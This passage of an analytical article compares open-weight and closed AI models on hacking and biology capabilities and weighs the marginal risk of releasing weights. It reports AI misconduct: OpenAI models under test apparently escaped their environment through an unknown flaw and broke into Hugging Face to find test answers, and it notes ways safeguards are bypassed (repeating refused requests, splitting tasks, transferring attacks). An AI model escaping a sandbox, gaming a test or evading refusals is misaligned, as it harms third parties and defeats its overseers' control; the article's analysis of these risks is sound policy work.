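An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds, rather than getting stuck at the same step every time. The short-task comparison also leaves out all tasks that were difficult for either model, and AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

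#### What the simulated network leaves out

The network has no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have made sure a path to the goal exists. A real attacker has to get in, may find no such path, and may lose access after one careless step. These differences make the absolute results look more alarming than they should.

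The simplified network affects the lag less, because closed and open-weight models were both tested on it. But the lag could be longer on a defended network if closed models are also better at avoiding mistakes. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them. It encountered few refusals, and when V4 Pro declined a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

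### Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in the days between its launch and the release of its weights. Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

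The score is the share of milestones the model reaches. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code or causing a crash up to running any code the attacker likes. A model can therefore score respectably without ever finishing an exploit.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it didn't complete a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models scored 76.2% on average and completed an average of 20 full exploits, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

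On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

With only one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least one, so an unreliable model could still damage careless companies. The model would be much less useful to a spy who needed to get into one particular network.

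UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores also draw on tests of other skills, so K3's is less certain. Still, K3 was well behind the best closed models and ahead of every earlier open-weight model on both tests.

The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion using its own unpublished tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's long attack scenarios, but solved none of the tasks involving open-ended research on real software. Irregular thought K3's main weakness was reliability over long tasks, not a lack of basic security knowledge.

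### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos at building exploits

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, five weeks after the K3 assessment. The next month, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that it could build complete exploits on its own. On ExploitBench, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

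By this measure, defenders had at most 143 days to prepare for open-weight models that could build exploits, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Those outside Anthropic's programme had less time because they couldn't use Mythos.

As a competitor, Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger, but CAISI had independently found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking twelve days before Anthropic published. On Anthropic's internal test of 100 randomly chosen exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on only 4%, though GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded on none.

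Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open-weight model. The first closed model to complete any seems to have been GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The open-weight K3 followed in July 2026, so on this test defenders had about seven months to prepare.

GLM-5.3's successes may partly come from remembering code it saw in training. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked the model to find them. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily bias comparisons between open and closed models.

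Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws and found several that attackers could exploit in widely used software, so memory can't explain all of the model's results. Because people guided those sessions, the findings are better evidence that GLM-5.3 helps an expert than that it can replace one.

Epoch AI's hacking index gives a longer lag. In October, Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two results probably differ because the index combines many hacking skills, while Anthropic compared the two models on one of them, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security. An open-weight model can therefore match Mythos at building exploits but still trail it at hacking in general.

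### When the fix reveals the flaw

Preparation time is meant to let defenders repair software before attackers have equally good tools, but repairs can also help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a security fix as soon as Mozilla publishes it, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Users stay exposed until the next release reaches them. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap.

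*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. Just visiting a malicious page could have exposed the files on a user's computer and the passwords saved in their browser.

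A six-month lag doesn't protect a Firefox user if a flaw becomes public this week and an existing open-weight model can exploit it before the update arrives. The defender then has only the patch gap in which to act. Using AI to find more flaws could make the problem worse for a while, because each published fix gives attackers another clue.

Mozilla could shorten the gap by shipping fixes faster or publishing them later. Slow updates are a bigger problem for other systems, such as hospital equipment or industrial machinery, where a fix may take months to install. But the experiment covered only one browser, and a fix doesn't always make the flaw so easy to find.

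### Kimi K3.1 Pro's 74.7%

Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's July score and almost the same as the closed models' average that month. The table collects scores from three sets of tests. CAISI published the first on 8 July, and the joint assessment followed on 23 July. Moonshot's figures, which IT之家 reproduced, date from the autumn.

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Moonshot |
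|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24.4 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | – | – |
| Strongest closed models, average | – | 76.2 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 54.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 74.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100 |

At face value, K3.1 Pro reached the July average when its weights came out in November, just over three months after the joint test. The true lag would be somewhat longer, because the closed models were already on the market or in use before the test.

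The scores aren't strictly comparable, though. CAISI used its own version of the benchmark and switched off the closed models' external safeguards. Moonshot left the safeguards on, which may have lowered the closed models' scores. Moonshot's column has no models in common with the other two, so its scores can't be converted to their scales. Even in the two government tests, GLM-5.2 received slightly different scores.

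K3.1 Pro is K3 with extra reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement from 32% to 75% may come from Moonshot's setup, but if most of it is real, the extra training greatly increased the model's ability to build exploits, even though Moonshot had tried to limit that ability.

Comparisons within Moonshot's column are safer. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored 8 points below Fable 5.1 and 25 below Astra, which reached every milestone. On ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and Astra 42.4%. ExploitGym is probably the better guide to the gap between the two, since Astra can't score any higher on ExploitBench.

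K3.1 Pro may not be the strongest open-weight model at hacking in every respect. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, it scored 81%, while the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fifth of its size, scored 85.7%. One developer's restraint gives defenders little extra time to prepare if another developer releases a comparable model.

### Was Mowshowitz right about Mythos?

In July, Mowshowitz predicted that an open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year unless the Chinese government intervened. His prediction came true for building exploits four months before that deadline. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, and K3.1 Pro scored higher than GLM-5.3 in Moonshot's.

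But his standard was more demanding than that. He thought Mythos stood apart because it could combine many skills and carry out whole operations at scale without supervision. GLM-5.3's three scenarios out of 13 don't show that it can do this, and Epoch AI's index suggests that it was still behind. K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate in general capability, but high scores on separate exploits aren't enough to show that it can carry out whole operations either. With less than four weeks of the year left, the prediction looks correct for the skill that worried people most but unproven for the rest.

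The strongest closed models tested in July already scored well above CAISI's figure for Mythos, so a model that matched Mythos in August or November would still have been behind the best closed models.

### Biology

A model's hacking skill is easier to measure than its skill in biology. Testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see within minutes whether it works. Testing whether a model helps someone make a dangerous virus would require people, a laboratory and weeks or months of work, much of it too dangerous to attempt. Most biological tests are therefore questions or exercises on a computer.

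#### Comparisons with closed models

The most careful comparison of open-weight and closed models is still the one OpenAI made in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. On practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of the closed model o3, according to Zhang, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Since o3 was then about four months old, the lag on this test was probably four months or a little more. All of these models are now far out of date.

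A more recent result comes from GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgment on long, ambiguous problems in computational biology. Mowshowitz reports that K3 beat both Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which was only three months old, and that no earlier open-weight model had come close. But nobody had tested Mythos, and Fable refused most of the questions, so the result doesn't show whether K3 trailed the best closed models, or by how much.

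Moonshot's results for K3.1 Pro include another biology test, BioMysteryBench. Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 81.9%, and K3.1 Pro had 80.6%. All six models compared, three closed and three open-weight, were within three points of each other. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-6 Astra on this test, although it scored less than half as much as Astra on very hard expert questions. Either the gap between open-weight and closed models in this kind of biology has almost disappeared, or the test no longer separates strong models well.

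#### What Reflection measured

In July Mowshowitz complained that nobody seemed to run standard biology tests on open-weight models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has since partly filled that gap by comparing the scores of 13 open-weight models, including Beam, with those of human experts.

| Test | Expert reference | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
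| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text only | 21.1% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% (Beam) |

The best models scored well above the experts on all four tests, and all 13 models did on the last one. The ranking varied by test. Beam came eighth in molecular biology but first on dangerous pathogens, so even a good measure of a model's general biology skill wouldn't show exactly how it ranks on the riskiest part.

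These results don't measure the lag, because Reflection tested no closed models. It wanted to know whether Beam added to what people could already download, and other open-weight models are the right comparison for that. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise compares a coding model only with other open models.

*BioTIER* (2026) points out that closed developers keep most of their biology tests private. Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" in biology and chemistry. K3 ranked above both models on Artificial Analysis's general index, so it might well cross the same thresholds. But each company uses its own scale, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests on K3.

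#### Whether the answers help anyone

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. They did no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans.

The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people using K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

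The trial was too small to support that conclusion, since a result like this would be quite likely even if K3 gave serious help to one novice in ten. The trial also had no group working without AI or with a closed model, so it can't show how much K3 added to an ordinary web search, or whether Claude or GPT would have helped more. The participants were beginners, and someone with laboratory training might get more out of the same answers.

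Earlier research is mixed. OpenAI's study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans written with and without AI. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that describes both studies, also cites evidence that current frontier models can give accurate guidance on advanced laboratory work. The review cautions that a good test score doesn't establish that a model can complete an experiment.

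Beam refused dangerous biological requests that a model ought to decline 64.6% of the time. Muse Glimmer, another open-weight model, refused 77.1% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, but none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9% of the time.

CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested. As with hacking, someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may learn more from a less capable open-weight model.

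Defenders in biology could therefore have as little as the three months between GPT-5.5 and K3 to prepare, or much longer if closed labs have abilities that public tests don't capture. This uncertainty matters more in biology than in hacking because biological defences take longer to build. A browser company can send out a fix in days, but better screening of DNA orders requires agreement among many companies and governments, and a new vaccine takes months at best.

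## Whether an open release adds to the risk

Publishing a dangerous model doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous. If attackers can already get something just as good, the release changes little. Researchers therefore try to estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The risk that an open release adds is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Without it, people would still have search engines, hacking tools, closed models and every open-weight model they have already downloaded. The release can reduce risk if it helps defenders more than attackers.

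The standard framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
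6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add beyond existing technologies. It checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six incomplete. Researchers who skip steps can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but whether this adds to the risk depends partly on whether the same information is already on the internet.

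Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but an open image model can be fine-tuned on one person's photos and then run on a laptop by someone with no special skill. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

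The low rating for software flaws depended on assumptions that now look doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two and a half years later, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working exploits. Their method still applies, but someone would have to redo the analysis.

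### How small increases add up

By January 2025 experts broadly agreed on judging open releases by their marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, kept the idea but added a warning. Small increases can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. It cites a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen with the apt title *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*

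Suppose, for example, that criminals carry out 100 serious AI-assisted attacks a year, and each new open-weight model raises that number by 7%. Each developer releases its model if it expects attacks to rise by less than 10% from their level just before the release.

| Release | Attacks a year afterwards | Increase from this release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 107 | 7% | 7% |
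| 5th | 140 | 7% | 40% |
| 10th | 197 | 7% | 97% |

All ten releases pass, and the number of attacks nearly doubles.

Comparing every release with the start would avoid this, but closed models and ordinary hacking tools also improve over the same period, so some of the increase would have happened without any open release. The start is therefore also a poor baseline for the world "without it".

Two developers can also cause harm together even if neither release adds risk by this measure. If they publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, because the other model was available anyway. Holding back would have helped only if both had done it.

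Developers already use baselines that rise in this way. Reflection, OpenAI and Meta compared their new models with existing open-weight ones. Now that K3 is out, another company could publish a model with the same knowledge of biology and correctly report almost no marginal risk.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. But they also suggest basing the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed it and lighter measures for those well below it. Because the frontier moves, this approach can have the same flaw as the invented example. In April 2026, an open-weight model with all of Mythos Preview's abilities would have warranted the most intensive testing. By December, closed models were well ahead of Mythos Preview, and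 the same open-weight model might have qualified for less scrutiny, even though a hospital's old software was no harder to break into.

### The case that a release adds little

People who think open releases add little risk usually argue that closed models can be misused too, that similar models are already available, and that attackers mostly lack skills and materials, which a model can't give them.

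People can get closed models to misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. Users can also split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. Even a watchful developer may not recognise misuse, because a request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

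The effect of removing safeguards depends on how often they fail. If attackers get past a closed model's safeguards half the time, removing the safeguards at most doubles their successes for the same number of attempts. If they get past only once in a hundred tries, it could multiply their successes by a hundred. So as closed developers improve their safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open-weight model goes up. The success rate of published attacks was falling through 2025 but was still fairly high.

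Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, which would leave it with no safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed case as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A government that expects its main adversaries to steal the best models anyway has less reason to worry about them downloading slightly worse ones, though this reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary criminals.

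The availability of similar models is a good argument for most open releases, since dozens of open-weight models appear every year that are no better at anything dangerous than those already available. It doesn't work well for the few that matter most, which do something no earlier open-weight model could. GLM-5.3, for example, built complete exploits on its own. Such a release may add risk even if a closed model has the same skill, because the closed model's provider monitors its use and can ban users.

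The argument about skills and materials is strongest in biology. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that defences at later steps, such as the purchase of DNA, may be more effective. An attacker still has to do the laboratory work. But an AI agent can supply some skills as well as facts, and hacking needs no materials beyond rented computers.

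Finding no evidence of harm also does little to show that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model it had tested extensively, might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of an open-weight model with similar abilities is unlikely to be any more certain.

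### The case that a release adds much

Those who think an open release adds a great deal of risk argue that the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, recall it, or prevent users from removing its safeguards. They add that publication gives the model to every kind of attacker at once.

How much it matters to lose monitoring depends on how well monitoring works. Anthropic could describe in detail how other labs had distilled Claude, but only after those labs had held millions of exchanges with it. Even if nobody stops the first attack, the risk of being identified afterwards may seriously deter criminals. That risk is much lower for someone who runs a downloaded model on rented hardware.

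Recalling a model is valuable only if someone discovers a danger after the release and attackers have no equally good substitute. If three comparable models are available, recalling one does little. The ability to recall would be worth a lot for the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, which is also the case where the developer knows least about what will happen. Taking a model off the main websites is still a significant barrier to casual troublemakers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though determined ones can find other copies.

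Letting users remove safeguards adds more risk when the model is stronger, because a weak model can't do much more harm once it stops refusing. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow.

An open release can also make the safeguards on closed models easier to bypass. Attackers can experiment on an open-weight model for as long as they like, find tricks that work, and then try them on a similar closed model. If they had experimented on the closed model instead, its owner would have noticed thousands of failed attempts. Comparing the two models' capabilities would not show this effect.

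The claim about reach is true, but some attackers gain more than others. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to those of the model's developer. The last group may include states that could build or steal a comparable model, so a release might add little to what they can do. Ordinary users can't run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro unless someone hosts an altered copy for them. Capable criminal groups with some money probably gain the most, because they can rent a cluster but could never train such a model.

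Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI systems, a frequently mentioned danger, off their list. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Amodei is less reassured and counts "serious alignment problems" among the reasons to be cautious about powerful models in general.

### The July 2026 letter

The argument became public on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced K3. Amid reports that US officials might restrict Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin,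 2026).

That headline was soon out of date. OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter on the first day but did so within three days. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to the copy on Microsoft's website. Anthropic had not signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout.

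The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to the attacks. Outsiders can study an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. The signatories compare this with open-source software, where letting everyone inspect the code has often proved more secure than hiding it.

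The comparison with open-source software works better for some dangers than for others. Opening a program's code helps people find flaws that would hurt its users, and those users have good reason to install the fix. But someone who wants to use a model to attack others has no reason to install better safeguards. Weights are also much harder to inspect than code, because nobody can spot a mistake by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading a line of code.

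The claim about research is more convincing. Some work on how models reason internally requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. This is a real benefit of open release, but researchers can do much of that work on a year-old model or one they receive under an agreement, so it is a weaker reason to release the newest and most dangerous model to everyone.

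Many of the signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, and other signatories host or build on such models. But OpenAI and Google also signed, though they sell mainly closed models. The letter opposes prohibition and premature restrictions, so a company could agree with it and still decide that its own best model is too dangerous to publish.

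### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, or that it wanted to protect its business from them. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control.

He disagreed about safety, writing that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. He also did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

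His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, but making enough doses and getting them to people took much longer. If both sides have the same model, the attacker may need to succeed only once, while the defenders have to organise factories, trials and clinics.

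The example depends on the model being able to get someone through the practical work, which no public test has shown. It still rebuts the general claim that equal access favours defenders, because even if AI could design a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, produce and distribute it.

Amodei wants to answer these questions with rigorous testing before release. Testing can show what a model can do, but it can't fully settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more, which also depends on how quickly people install updates, how well DNA suppliers screen orders and who tries to cause harm. People who accept all of a model's test results could therefore still disagree about releasing it.

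### Who gains more from the same model

In hacking, the balance between attackers and defenders is less clear than in Amodei's biology example. Zhang says the usual case for pessimism is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them. Defenders also hesitate to trust unreliable AI tools in important systems, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can simply try again. Zhang cites early polling that suggests experts increasingly agree that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

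Kapoor and colleagues argue for optimism because defenders have much better access to their own systems than attackers do. Defenders can search their code for flaws before publishing it and watch live traffic for signs of an attack, and AI lets them do both at a scale people couldn't manage.

Defenders also benefit from having the *same* model as the attacker. Suppose a program has 50 flaws and the defender's model finds 80% of them, so the defender fixes 40. An attacker using an equally good model that misses different flaws will almost certainly find at least one of the remaining ten. If the attacker uses the same model and it misses the same ten, it finds nothing. In practice the overlap is only partial, because a model can find new flaws when it runs again, but the example still supports the signatories' point that defenders need access to what attackers have.

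Using a model for defense works only if defenders can use it before attackers do and their fixes reach users. When a developer publishes weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day. A bank with a large security team might be ready within a week, but a small hospital that depends on an outdated scanner might not be ready within a year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best real example for the open side comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, where an autonomous AI system broke into the servers in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that attackers had previously used AI for single jobs such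 as writing phishing emails, but here the agents carried out the whole intrusion.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company's staff first tried to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events with the closed models Claude Opus and Fable. The record was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker.

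The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials and attack data inside the company.

Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company's models attacked another American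 company, which used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself.

The incident is strong evidence that safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders when they most need help. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats for security professionals, likewise warned defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

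The attack is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but was still good enough to analyse the attack, so defenders may get much of what they need from models that are less useful to attackers. The attack also shows that keeping weights closed doesn't prevent accidents. It is poor evidence of how well a closed model's safeguards protect the public, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced them for the test. If anyone could have downloaded the unreleased model, other people could have used the same ability against targets of their choice.

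Hugging Face could also have got help without an open release. OpenAI afterwards added the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions. If Hugging Face had already been a member, its staff might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a victim can't wait days for approval during an attack. Someone also has to decide who counts as trusted, and a two-person firm or a hospital in a poor country may never be approved. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

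SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sacks argued against stopping American models from doing tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. He said K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Mowshowitz replied that a filter that must catch every dangerous request will also block some harmless ones.

Even a good filter can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests containing attack code, 100 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 10% of everyone else's would stop 95 requests from attackers and 990 from legitimate users. Loosening the filter would help those users, and it might add little risk if GLM-5.2 can do the same task. But that is marginal-risk reasoning again, and it can ratchet in the same way, with each open release justifying still weaker safeguards on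 closed models.

### Concentration of power

The signatories of the July letter have another reason to think closed AI is dangerous. If a handful of companies control the best models, each company becomes a single point of failure for an essential technology. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. With an open-weight model, a hospital, a newspaper or another country's government can decide for itself.

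The US government's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June showed that this worry is realistic. Sacks called the leading closed labs a "duopoly" in revenue from AI models and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei denies this, and OpenAI signed the letter, but a company could end up with such power without seeking it.

Open weights only partly spread power. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models were unlikely to reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power. Nvidia, the letter's most prominent backer, is one of those suppliers. Only a few developers make the best open-weight models, and they can stop releasing weights at any time.

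It is similarly unclear whether open models make failures less widespread. Kapoor and colleagues expect customised models to behave more differently from one another, so that one flaw is less likely to affect everybody. Tse and colleagues worry that thousands of products may inherit the flaws of a few open models, whose developers can't force anyone to update. Both could be right about different flaws, because fine-tuning may change how a model talks to customers while leaving a deeper weakness in place.

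Amodei's greatest fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. He thinks publishing weights is irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army and police. Open models could still give other countries a fallback, though they wouldn't match a secret model that was far ahead.

Estimating marginal risk can't settle how much weight these concerns deserve. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to account for the downsides of not releasing. Those downsides can also accumulate. Each decision to keep a model closed may add very little to a few companies' power, but ten such decisions could add a lot.

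### Kimi K3, and a model like Mythos

In July, before K3's weights came out, Mowshowitz estimated about a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. He thought the most likely outcome was a modest increase in ordinary kinds of trouble.

These are one person's guesses, but they show why people can agree about the odds and still disagree about a release. A 2% chance of a serious mistake may seem acceptable for a very useful model. If ten releases each carried that chance independently, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18%. Mowshowitz expected later releases to be riskier than K3, which would make the combined chance higher.

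Ball similarly thought that releasing models as capable as K3 probably raises the danger slightly, but by too little for people to notice. He also thought the time was approaching when releasing frontier weights would be too dangerous for national security, unless there was a major technical breakthrough in safety. Ball, a longtime champion of open models, had written in 2024 that this might happen.

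Both men distinguished K3 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Suppose a developer published a model that matched Mythos Preview in everything, including the ability to combine many skills and run a whole attack without supervision. GLM-5.3 has already come close to Mythos at building exploits, so the release would mainly add the ability to run attacks autonomously and at scale.

A large software company could use the model to repair its products, but supporters of the release would have to explain how a slower defender would cope, such as a water utility that installs updates twice a year. They would also have to say what defenders would gain that they couldn't get from a trusted-access programme or a weaker open-weight model. Supporters should also be able to name a capability that would change their minds. Mowshowitz thinks the most vocal of them have no such limit, which would mean their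 position doesn't depend on marginal risk.

Opponents would have to show what attackers could do with the model that they can't do with GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. They would need a plan for defenders whom the closed labs don't trust or have never heard of, since Hugging Face was well known and still found itself locked out. They would also have to say what a delay would achieve. If another developer is likely to publish an equivalent in three months, then

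extra harm from releasing now ≈ extra harm per month × 3

and holding back is worthwhile only if those three months matter. They might matter a great deal if defenders used them to repair critical software, and very little if nobody did.

The risk added by an open release therefore depends on its date. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, publishing a model like it would have exposed thousands of flaws that nobody had started to fix. By early December, trusted defenders had been using Mythos to fix flaws for about eight months, and attackers had better open-weight models. Both changes reduce the marginal risk of the same release, although only the defenders' repairs make anyone safer.

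## Bans, testing and public funding

No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can still restrict who uses a model within its borders, try to influence the next release, or help defenders prepare. The best choice depends on what the government is worried about, and three worries dominate the American debate:

- Misuse: someone, anywhere in the world, uses a model for hacking or to make a biological weapon.
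- Dependence: American companies and agencies come to rely on Chinese models that may contain hidden flaws or stop arriving.
- Market share: cheap Chinese models take customers from American AI companies.

A measure that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others.

### The ban that officials considered in July 2026

Kimi K3's launch revived ideas that the Trump administration had already rejected once. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several ways to keep American companies away from Chinese models:

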